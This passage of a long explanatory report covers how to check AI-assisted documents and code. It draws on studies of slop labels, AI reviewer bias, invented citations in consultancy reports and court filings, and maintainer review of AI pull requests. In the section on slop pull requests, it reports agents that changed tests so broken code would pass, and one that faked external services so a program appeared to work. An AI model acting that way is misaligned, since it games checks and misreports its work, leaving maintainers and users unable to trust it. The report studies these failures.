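Relevance, information density and accuracy are the categories that come closest to substance. No category covers whether the author compared the options or checked a figure, because a reader often can't tell from the text.

Three professional copy-editors then labelled news articles and short answers to questions. The passages they highlighted overlapped by 64% to 80% between pairs of editors, but they barely agreed on which texts were slop overall. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the pairs scored between −0.12 and 0.11. This measure can understate agreement when one label is uncommon, but an alternative measure gave only 0.07 to 0.21.

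The editors agreed fairly well on the alternative measure about problems of accuracy (0.75) and density (0.55), but much less about relevance (0.24). Yet relevance problems were the strongest predictor that an editor would call a text slop. If a colleague dismisses a report as slop, the director should therefore ask which passage is at fault and what is wrong with it.

AI models did badly at the same task. Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini the same instructions as the editors, and the models' labels matched the editors' at close to chance level. The models labeled only 3% to 8% of the texts as slop, while the editors labeled 34%.

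GPT-5 seemed to do better when asked about one category at a time. It then found at least one problem in 80% of the news articles, close to the editors' 82%, but a model that flagged every article would have done about as well. The passages GPT-5 highlighted covered only about 3% of the text the editors had marked. Current models may do better, since GPT-5 dates from 2025.

### How much depends on the content supplied

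Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested how much the quality of AI writing depends on the detail in the user's prompt. They turned 50 literary writing tasks into short prompts averaging 30 words and detailed prompts averaging 180. They scored the results from 1 to 10 with a model they had trained on professional writers' edits.

The AI models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6 with the short prompts, and the newer ones reached about 7 with the detailed prompts. Student writers from creative writing programmes had a median of 8.6 when working from the same detailed material.

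The gap between people and models is partly a result of the scoring, because Chakrabarty and colleagues trained the scorer on 100 passages by award-winning authors and gave every passage a 10. The comparison between prompts is fairer, because the same scorer judged both sets of AI texts. The tasks were literary and the models are now old, so the gaps may differ in size for business reports.

Still, the detailed prompts were often half to three-quarters as long as the passage they asked for, so the user had already supplied much of the content. The manager's two lines could not supply much of the content for twenty pages. The director would probably learn more by asking what the manager gave the chatbot than by examining the prose style.

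### Asking an AI reviewer

The simplest way to use an AI reviewer is to paste in the report and ask whether it is good, but researchers often ask for a comparison instead. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave models a question and two answers, one known to be better. They told the models to compare the answers on six criteria, such as helpfulness and accuracy, and to ignore length and order. The models had to give a short explanation that ended with a verdict. To measure bias, the researchers changed something that should not matter, for example by adding a fake citation to the worse answer. They then measured how much more often the verdict changed than when they repeated the original prompt.

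Earlier studies found that AI reviewers favoured longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own writing. Fake references and rich formatting also biased them. Some of these biases may come from preference training. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that, in one set of pairs where experts had preferred the human text, GPT-4o matched the experts' choice only 7.5% of the time.

AI reviewers' preference for length has shrunk, at least on some tests. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 AI reviewers and found a preference about a tenth as large as in 2023 research. Agreement scores also rose with newer models, from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.61 for GPT-5.4, where 1 is perfect.

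*Judging the Judges* (2026) found larger differences between models. Some still preferred an answer the researchers had padded, while Claude tended to prefer the shorter one. Lukassen and colleagues found that five models from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when the two answers swapped places. But emotional tone, fake citations and padding could still sway them, and padding now tended to count against a good answer.

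Companies that screen many documents may be tempted to use a cheaper kind of AI reviewer, which gives a probability for each possible verdict but no explanation. Lukassen and colleagues found that these reviewers were more biased. When they rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical reviewer's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

AI reviewers are good at noticing that something is missing when they can compare an answer with a complete version. In *Judging the Judges*, the models chose the complete answer over a shortened one in 88% to 100% of pairs. The Polish plan is missing a budget, but the director has no complete plan for an AI reviewer to compare it with.

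Her acceptance criteria can partly fill that gap. For each one, she could ask the reviewer to quote the passage that meets it or report that there is none, and to give its verdict only at the end. She can then read the quotations herself. Desai and colleagues found some support for this order in their work on detection, where asking GPT-6.1 Sol for its observations before its verdict raised its accuracy at recognising human ideas in AI prose by more than ten points.

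Better prompts do not always help, though. *Judging the Judges* tested 20 combinations of model and prompting strategy, and only two gave statistically significant improvements after correction for the number of tests.

Access to sources also matters. Without the company's accounts, a reviewer can confirm that a plan has a budget, but can judge the figures only by whether they seem plausible. If the director attaches the accounts, the reviewer can check the figures against them.

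An AI reviewer that gives the same verdict every time may still be wrong, and its explanation may persuade the reader to accept that verdict. Before relying on one, the director could test it on ten old reports, including some that turned out to be unusable. If it approves most of the unusable ones, its approval of the Polish plan is weak evidence that the plan is usable.

### Surface signs that bear on substance

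A few features of a text are worth looking for whoever wrote it, because they suggest that somebody skipped part of the work.

| Sign | Why it matters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The text would fit any other client unchanged | Nobody has applied judgement to this client's situation | Partly tested: problems with relevance were the strongest predictor of a "slop" label (Shaib and colleagues). Swapping the client's name is practitioners' advice. |
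| It mentions no rejected option | There may have been no comparison behind the recommendation | Practitioners' advice only |
| It contains no number that could prove wrong | The reader has nothing definite to check | Partly tested: precise detail points to human ideas (Desai and colleagues), but nobody tested whether those ideas were sound |
| The summary is longer than the content | The text has little information for its length | Partly tested: low density also predicted a "slop" label (Shaib and colleagues). Comparing the lengths is practitioners' advice. |

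The director can test for the first sign by replacing her company's name with a rival's and seeing which sentences become false. If hardly any do, the plan contains little about her own company. She can test for the last sign by crossing out everything that repeats an earlier point or that she already knew, then comparing what is left with the summary.

The plan's €340 million forecast is so loosely defined that she couldn't be sure it was wrong even in 2030. A useful number needs a clear definition and, if it is a forecast, a date early enough to affect her decision. "At least three distributors will quote below €900 a machine by March" would meet both conditions.

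These signs can also appear in good work. A safety procedure should fit many clients, and a memo about a legal requirement may have no alternatives to reject. The tests behind the table used other kinds of text (Shaib and colleagues used mainly news articles and short answers), so they do not show how often each sign would identify a bad business plan.

The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a plan is sound either, because a chatbot can add a rejected option or a precise figure on request. When Desai and colleagues had AI models describe one another's writing, the models reported that Claude's opinion pieces were full of accurate detail, but that Gemini's news articles contained invented sources and quotations. Both kinds of text look specific, so the director would still have to look up the details.

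## Checking a document: sources, quotations and figures

The director can look up the details faster if she works in a fixed order. Each step in the table catches a fault that the step before it misses.

| Step | What it catches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the claims that the conclusion depends on | Important claims with no source | The €340 million forecast |
| 2. Find out whether each source exists | Invented references | A market survey that nobody published |
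| 3. Compare the source with the claim | Real sources that the author misquoted or misreported | The survey gives €34 million |
| 4. Ask whether the source supports the use made of it | Accurate reports of irrelevant or outdated material | The survey covers cafés, not offices |
| 5. Recompute the key figures | Wrong totals from correct inputs | Three costs that add up to more than the stated total |
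| 6. In a spreadsheet, look for typed-in values where formulas should be | Results that do not change when an input does | A profit that stays the same when the price falls |

To make the list, she starts from the recommendation and works backwards to the claims that would change her decision if they were false.

She can also ask the manager for a copy of the source page for each important claim. This takes a few minutes for a manager who has read the sources, and it will lead one who hasn't to discover the gaps before she does.

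### References to works that do not exist

The quickest way to test a reference is to search for its exact title in a library catalogue or scholarly database, then open its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give an article. Models that cite a real article usually get the title right but often get the DOI wrong, so a broken DOI alone doesn't prove that the article is invented.

A catalogue search would have exposed the problem in the best-known consultancy case. In July 2025 the Australian government published Deloitte's review of the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The review cited a book attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, with publisher, year and page numbers. The book appears in a journalist's list of suspected errors, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at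 the University of Sydney, had spotted the problem after finding more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to colleagues, according to Accounting Times.

Fortune (2025) reported that the review also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, is real, so a search for its name would not have exposed the invention. Someone had to look for the quoted words in the judgment itself.

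Deloitte admitted using AI and agreed to repay the last instalment of its A$439,000 fee, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. DEWR's web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) describes the changes in the new version as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. That may be a fair description for the findings about software defects, which do not depend on an academic book, but it is less reassuring for the legal parts, where a court judgment is the evidence.

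Lawyers have made the same excuse in court. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, a 2025 dispute between a homeless man and a London council, the claimant's barrister cited five cases that did not exist. The council's lawyers noticed when they could not find them. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that the claimant's solicitors angered the judge, Mr Justice Ritchie, by calling the false citations "cosmetic errors". He could not establish that AI was responsible, but he ordered the legal team to pay wasted costs and referred them to their regulators.

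Two senior judges then considered *Ayinde* together with a claim against Qatar National Bank. They decided against contempt proceedings in either case, but told heads of chambers and managing partners to ensure everyone in their organisations understood their duties when using AI, as New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports. According to the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), 18 of the 45 cases cited in the bank case did not exist, and many of the real ones did not contain the quotations attributed to them or support the arguments.

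Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions. It listed 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin counted 462 filings in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and credits better AI models and tools for most of the decline. The recent figures may still rise, because he is still adding cases from earlier quarters. The list grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but he had logged only 117 cases for the fourth quarter.

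Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database includes decisions where a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, and a few where nobody confirmed the use of AI. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, attributed 885 of the 1,492 American entries in October to people representing themselves and 587 to lawyers. The database is therefore not a count of dishonest lawyers, and it can't give an error rate either, since nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered.

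Lawyers still cite cases that AI has invented. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court, apparently after an internet search returned an AI answer. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. In one, a £16 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister based an argument on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge.

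Even experts on language models publish invented references. The Singapore librarian Aaron Tay describes a study by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe that found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three major conferences on language technology. Almost all were from 2025, and all had passed peer review, though a title search would have exposed the false references. Reviewers seldom look up every reference, and authors may not either. In a survey of 97 researchers that Tay also cites, 41.5% said they copied ready-formatted references without checking them.

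The problem extends well beyond those conferences. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that at least 146,932 citations from 2025 were hallucinated. That is about one in 750 of all the references examined, though the share for 2025 alone must be higher. Most references in published papers therefore exist, so a reader who finds an invented one has good reason to distrust that paper.

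Some invented references closely resemble real ones. Nature (2026) reports that the researcher Guillaume Cabanac found a citation with a title similar to that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. The citation listed Nature as the journal, although he had never formally published the paper, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. Someone who searched for the title and accepted the nearest match might have mistaken the reference for a real one with a typo.

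### Real sources that do not support the claim

A checker who finds a near match should open the source. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued funding notices that required teen pregnancy programmes to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Seven footnotes supported the idea. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes what happened when Kate Talmor, a lawyer for organisations challenging the notices, checked them.

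Two of the articles did not exist. Three more citations named real authors but listed journals that had never published the articles, and the titles resembled work those authors had published elsewhere. Correcting the journal names would not have fixed the argument, because some of the real articles were about other subjects. The notices cited an article about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners to support claims about how adolescents make sexual decisions, and a review of family planning methods to support a claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent.

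Judge Christopher Cooper quoted Talmor's findings in an August opinion and called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not need to know who or what had written them. The law reserved most of the programme's money for approaches that rigorous studies had already shown to work, so the department needed evidence for body literacy, which the footnotes did not provide.

Checking that a source exists is even less useful when the subject of a claim is a well-known organisation. KPMG's report on companies' use of AI agents, published in October 2025, described projects at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. All four told the Financial Times that the descriptions were wrong (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). The AI-detection company GPTZero had found the errors, and KPMG withdrew the report in June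 2026. An email to each organisation before publication would probably have exposed the errors. In November, critics alleged that an Accenture report contained as many as 15 invented citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*).

In a test by the legal AI company Harvey, even the strongest models wrote briefs that cited real cases but had serious faults. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that the models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had since set aside, conceded points unnecessarily, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Checking the citations against a list of overturned cases would catch the outdated decisions, but only a lawyer who knows the client's case is likely to notice an unnecessary concession.

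Correcting the reference can leave the false claim in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false statements of law. This made the brief harder to check, because readers could no longer test the claims by searching a judgment for the quoted words. An Oregon court had already rejected a similar repair in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. According to Vaquill, lawyers in that case deleted the invented cases but left the legal claims that depended on them, and the court called it a cover-up. The fees and penalties came to $110,204, the largest sum Vaquill found for an American case involving a lawyer.

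When a source turns out to be false, the director should cross out the claim as well as the footnote, then reread the conclusion without that claim. She can restore the claim if the manager finds real support for it.

A document can be unusable because of how it was written, even if every word in it has a source. In an English assault case that Bot Mutiny describes, a police officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with the mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a victim statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make a reader weep. A court uses such a statement to learn from the victim how the crime affected them. Comparing the statement with the transcript might reveal exaggeration, but the statement would still have been written to increase the sentence rather than to give the victim's own account. The Court of Appeal left the four-year sentence in place but said no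 officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.

### Totals and spreadsheets

Probably the most serious consultancy case of autumn 2026 involved wrong sums as well as invented references. Western Australia's government paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a cost-benefit analysis of merging three universities in Perth. In early October a Reddit user pointed out references to works that did not exist. Deloitte called them minor errors, and the government ordered it to correct and reissue the report. Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) takes its title from that order.

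Guardian Australia then examined the appendix. Two costs of merging Curtin University with the University of Western Australia came to A$659 million, but the report gave a total of A$399 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). Adding the two costs would have revealed the A$260 million error. The government is now seeking a quick refund.

The government said it had been told that the errors do not change the report's modelling or findings. That is possible, because the model might use the two correct costs and not the faulty total. Checking which spreadsheet cells feed the final result would settle the question. The wrong sums came to light only after the government had asked for corrected references, so an invented source is a good reason to check the arithmetic too.

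A column of figures can add up correctly even when some rows don't belong in it. In September 2026 Wellington's mayor, Andrew Little, said that large parts of a $435,000 Deloitte report on council staffing were AI-generated. The report counted some staff twice and overstated costs by $21.5 million, according to Cross (2026), in *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing*. To catch double counting, a checker has to compare the rows with an outside record such as the payroll.

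Cross adds that the report had a warning in small print not to rely on its assumptions for decisions until somebody had validated them. The warning is no substitute for that validation if the council wanted the report to support a decision.

A reader can test a figure with a rough division before looking for its source. Suppose Poland has 200,000 offices large enough to buy a coffee machine. The plan's forecast of €340 million a year would then mean €1,700 per office per year. That would be a lot for machines that last several years, though it might be reasonable if the figure includes coffee. The division does not prove the forecast wrong, but it gives the director a reason to ask what the figure includes.

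To check a spreadsheet, she should first display the formulas instead of the results, which most programs can do with one command. Inputs such as prices and staff numbers should be typed in, ideally with a note of their source. Totals, profits and forecasts should be formulas. A bare number in a row of formulas often means that someone pasted over a calculation or that an AI model wrote in the answer without building the formula.

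She can also change an input and see whether the result changes. If she doubles the price of a machine and the profit stays the same, the profit does not depend on the price, whatever the labels imply. This test can find a typed-in number even when the number is currently correct, which recomputing the total cannot do.

Formulas need checking too. A common fault is a sum that stops one row short because somebody later added a cost at the bottom. Hidden rows, mixed currencies and monthly figures in an annual column can also produce a plausible but wrong total without triggering an error message.

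### Error rates of research agents and citation checkers

Research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations, still make citation errors. In tests of commercial models and research agents, 3% to 13% of the cited web addresses appeared never to have existed, and 5% to 18% did not open. Some of the dead links had once led to real pages. The research agents had the highest rate of invented addresses, although they also gave far more citations.

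A low error rate can still spoil most documents. Researchers at Princeton gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations, as Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, more than some earlier models. If each of the 20 citations in a brief had that chance of being false, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false citation would be

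1 − (1 − 0.0657)²⁰ = 0.74.

Newer models also put more citations in each document, so a checker may have more work even if the rate falls. GPT-5.1 is no longer current, and the decline in Charlotin's count suggests that later tools do better, at least at avoiding invented cases.

Connecting a model to a database of real documents does not remove the problem, because the model can still misreport a document it retrieves. Legal research tools that use such databases hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, so the rate is not comparable with Princeton's count of invented citations.

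Asking for more citations may make a document's references less reliable. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references, but without them, the systems made unsupported claims more often. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a criterion such as "at least ten sources" will produce ten references without ensuring that anyone has read them.

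Automated checkers are good at testing whether cited sources can be found. When researchers gave agents a tool to test their own links, the share of links that did not open fell by a factor of 6 to 79, depending on the model. For court cases, the non-profit Free Law Project offers a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. A flag may mean only that the collection lacks the case, so a person still has to look elsewhere before accusing anyone.

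Hicks, writing for the same organisation, warns that the service does not check whether a case supports the point it is cited for. The teen pregnancy footnotes show how much a check like this can miss. A checker that tested only whether the articles existed would have rejected two of the five bad references. It might have flagged the other three for naming the wrong journal, but all three would have passed if someone had corrected the journal names.

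An AI reviewer that has the source can do a first check of the claim against it, quoting the passage it relies on, as it would when checking the acceptance criteria. The legal research tools' error rates are a reason for a person to find that passage in the original whenever the claim would change the decision.

### An audit of a memo with twelve claims

The memo, figures and checking times in this example are invented to show how the steps work together. After the director rejects the Polish plan, the manager sends a two-page memo with a spreadsheet, recommending a contract with a Warsaw distributor and predicting a first-year profit of €51,000. The director's assistant lists twelve claims, ten of which affect the decision.

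| Claim in the memo | Basis given | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The distributor serves 6,000 offices | Distributor's letter | Correct |
| 2. 60% of offices will buy a machine this year | Trade survey | The survey covers cafés and hotels |
| 3. One in four of those will choose ours | Manager's estimate | Nothing to look up |
| 4. We will sell 900 machines | Claims 1 to 3 | Correct sum, but it depends on claim 2 |
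| 5. Each machine will sell for €1,000 | Company price list | Correct |
| 6. The distributor keeps 25% | Draft contract | The contract says 30% |
| 7. Each machine costs us €600 to make and ship | Company accounts | Correct |
| 8. Fixed costs will be €84,000 | List of three costs | The costs add up to €114,000 |
| 9. First-year profit will be €51,000 | Spreadsheet | Typed in, and wrong after corrections |
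| 10. A sales office would lose €200,000 in its first year | Consultancy report | No such report exists |
| 11. The Polish market has grown by 8% a year | Magazine article | Not checked, since it would not change the decision |
| 12. Warsaw has more cafés than Copenhagen | Travel website | Not checked, since it would not change the decision |

The assistant spends an hour and 40 minutes on the audit and finds five faults.

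| Step | Minutes | What the assistant finds |
|---|---|---|
| List the claims and mark the important ones | 15 | No fault yet, but two claims can wait |
| Look for the six sources behind the important claims | 20 | The consultancy report does not exist |
| Read the other five sources | 25 | The distributor's share is 30%, not 25% |
| Ask whether they support the memo's use of them | 15 | The survey is about cafés and hotels |
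| Recompute sales, fixed costs and profit | 15 | The total for fixed costs leaves out €30,000 |
| Inspect the spreadsheet | 10 | Someone typed in the profit |

If the assistant had stopped after looking for the sources, the director would have known that the memo had no evidence against a sales office. She would still have believed in the €51,000 profit. The profit even passes a quick recalculation from the memo's own figures, because the company would receive €750 for each machine after the distributor's 25%:

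900 × (€750 − €600) − €84,000 = €51,000.

The fault in the spreadsheet appears only when the assistant enters the correct share and fixed costs and the profit stays at €51,000. With a 30% share, the company receives €700 for each machine, so the true result is

900 × (€700 − €600) − €114,000 = −€24,000.

Correcting only the share would leave a profit of €6,000, and correcting only the costs would leave €21,000. Correcting both turns the profit into a loss. An assistant who stopped after finding one error could have reported that the plan still made money.

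The sales forecast is still doubtful because its 60% figure comes from the wrong kind of business, but the director can continue without a perfect forecast. At €100 a machine, the company must sell 1,140 machines to cover its fixed costs, or one for every five or six of the distributor's offices. She can ask the distributor how many of those offices bought the last new machine it introduced.

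## Checking code: from passing tests to usable software

If the director signs with the Warsaw distributor, her company will need a program that prices its orders. A program is easier to check than a memo in one respect, because anyone can run it and see what it does. Programmers also write tests, which are small programs that run the code on an input and compare the result with the right answer. One test might enter an order for ten coffee machines and check that the bill comes to €9,000. A computer can often run hundreds of tests in a few minutes and repeat them after every change.

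Tests can therefore check part of the substance of code automatically, which is rarely possible for a market plan. But tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and an AI agent may have written both the code and the tests, so a pass may show little about whether the code does what the task requires.

Most projects also have a person review the code. A programmer proposes a change in a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the main version. Maintainers have to work with the code afterwards, so they usually want more from it than passing tests.

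### Changes that pass the tests but not the review

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, has twice compared the two standards. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent could not see the original programmers' tests, and its attempts passed them 38% of the time.

METR's staff then examined 15 of the agent's changes, four of which had passed all the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one did not do its main job correctly. The staff estimated that these four would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the average time the original programmers had needed for a whole task. The agent had saved some work, but the test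 results made these changes look finished.

Four changes is a small sample, and the reviewers did not maintain either project. METR (2026) dealt with both problems by hiring four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real programming tasks, to review 296 changes by five AI models. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

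The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

Some of these changes did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of these faults differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found that more of its passing changes failed at their main purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

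The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after comments, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. But METR also favoured the models by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the most common fault in the earlier study.

### Newer benchmarks

Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, so the one-half figure describes models that are now old. Benchmark designers have since tried to measure directly whether a change is fit to merge. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents 150 tasks built with the help of more than 20 maintainers, with about 40 hours of work on each. A solution fails if it has any fault for which a maintainer would reject it outright. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's checklist, which covers style and project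 conventions as well as correct behaviour. Cognition reported at launch that even the most capable models struggled. The company sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents.

Code can also pass its tests and still be insecure. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites a benchmark on which 57% of one agent's solutions worked but only 11.8% were secure. On a newer benchmark, built from 150 real vulnerabilities, the best of six leading agents wrote code that both worked and was secure in 25.1% of 450 tasks. Ordinary tests mostly check that a program does what its users want. An ordering program could pass all of them and still let one distributor read another's prices if nobody had written a test for that.

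Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI warns that tests from old pull requests may be too strict, because programmers wrote them to validate one solution. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that an independent judge disagreed with the tests' verdict in 32.4% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, which inherits its tests from existing projects, but in only 1.4% of runs on DeepSWE, whose designers wrote the checks by hand. When code fails a test, both the code and the test therefore need checking.

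### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

Open-source maintainers receive changes that nobody asked for, as well as the kind of wanted work that benchmarks use as tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests whose title or label called them slop, AI spam or something similar. After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects. The first dated from July 2024. There were at most five a month until September 2025, but 342 in May 2026.

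The projects merged only 11 of them. Half of the rejected ones were closed within about six hours. Only 14% of the contributors had said at the outset that they used AI. Maintainers could have several reasons for rejecting a pull request. The most common, and some that bear on testing, were:

| Maintainer's reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| Broke the project's rules on AI | 141 |
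| The changes made no sense | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 |
| Added nothing of value | 92 |
| Duplicated another open pull request | 76 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 |
| Did not fix the underlying problem | 64 |
| The program would not build | 42 |

A computer could have caught the 42 that would not build, but only someone who knows the project can see that a change is pointless. The label is less reliable evidence because 117 pull requests received it at least partly for looking machine-written, which is a poor guide to quality.

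Raskin and colleagues regard their count as a minimum, because many projects may reject such changes without labelling them. But two projects supplied 42% of the total, and the word "slop" became popular during the same period, so the rise in labels may exaggerate the rise in bad pull requests. The study also can't show what share of AI-written changes are bad, because it left out the ones maintainers liked.

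In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) looked at what reviewers say about the work. They collected 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News in September 2025 and used Claude Code to sort them into 15 themes. One of the researchers checked every label and changed 234.

One poster's team received 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. If each review took half an hour, every reviewer would spend two and a half hours a day on reviews. Another reviewer felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Others described agents that changed the tests so that broken code would pass. One agent made up external services and wrote stand-ins for them, so the program appeared to work even though the services did not exist.

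Baltes and colleagues searched for the phrase "ai slop" and dropped one thread because it was about using AI successfully. The posts therefore show what the burden is like for people who complain about it, but not how common it is. The survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) gives some idea of how common it is. Of 239 respondents, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

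Reviewers seem to be responding by looking less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. AI tools may have taken over some of the commenting, but comments fell for both kinds of change, which suggests that the extra volume has led reviewers to give all changes somewhat less attention.

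### The end of curl's bug bounty

The best-known casualty was the bug bounty for curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and is built into many other products. A bug bounty pays people who report security flaws. During 2025 the project received more and more AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist, and a volunteer had to investigate each one before dismissing it.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, first tried to keep the bounty going. According to the Linux news site LWN, he added a form for reporters to say whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better. The project announced in January 2026 that it would end the bounty, and closed it on 1 February.

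Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Between 15% and 16% of them described a real vulnerability, the same share as before the flood of slop or slightly higher. More of the rest than before identified an ordinary bug.

Ending the payments may have driven away people who were only after money, but that can't be the whole explanation, because maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Better models are the more likely common cause.

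The improvement did not reduce the curl team's workload. In a May post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg said that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, most of them long and detailed, and that he was working more than ever. True reports create work that the project needs to do, so handling them is not a waste like refuting false ones, but it still takes a small team's time, and there are now more true reports to handle.

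### Twice the pull requests, no more reversals

Inside companies, the evidence is more favourable to AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

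The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. AI may not account for all of the increase. When He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with their coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI multiplied the number of pull requests by about 1.5.

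The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers do not appear to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Quality did not visibly collapse either. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because something went wrong, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

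Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to about 84%. These results could mean that AI can adequately replace much human review. But reverts could also have stayed low because fewer people were looking for faults, since somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it.

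He and colleagues warn that reverts don't capture untraced defects, failures in use, or code that will be hard to change later. They chose a company with many new projects and no spending limit on AI tools, and they regard its gain as close to the most that other companies could expect.

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) ran code from before and after 30 merged pull requests in which AI agents claimed to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three fell short of the claim, and nine produced no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that the tests did not cover. Counting reverts would probably miss these faults. If the program still works, a project has little reason to undo a change that failed to make it faster, and may never discover the failure.

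The sample is small and covers only speed, which is hard to judge by reading code. Qi and colleagues also tested 23 rejected changes, though less thoroughly, and the claims held up for only six. A maintainer's approval therefore seems to be some evidence that a claim is true, but it doesn't prove that anyone has checked it.

### More code than finished software

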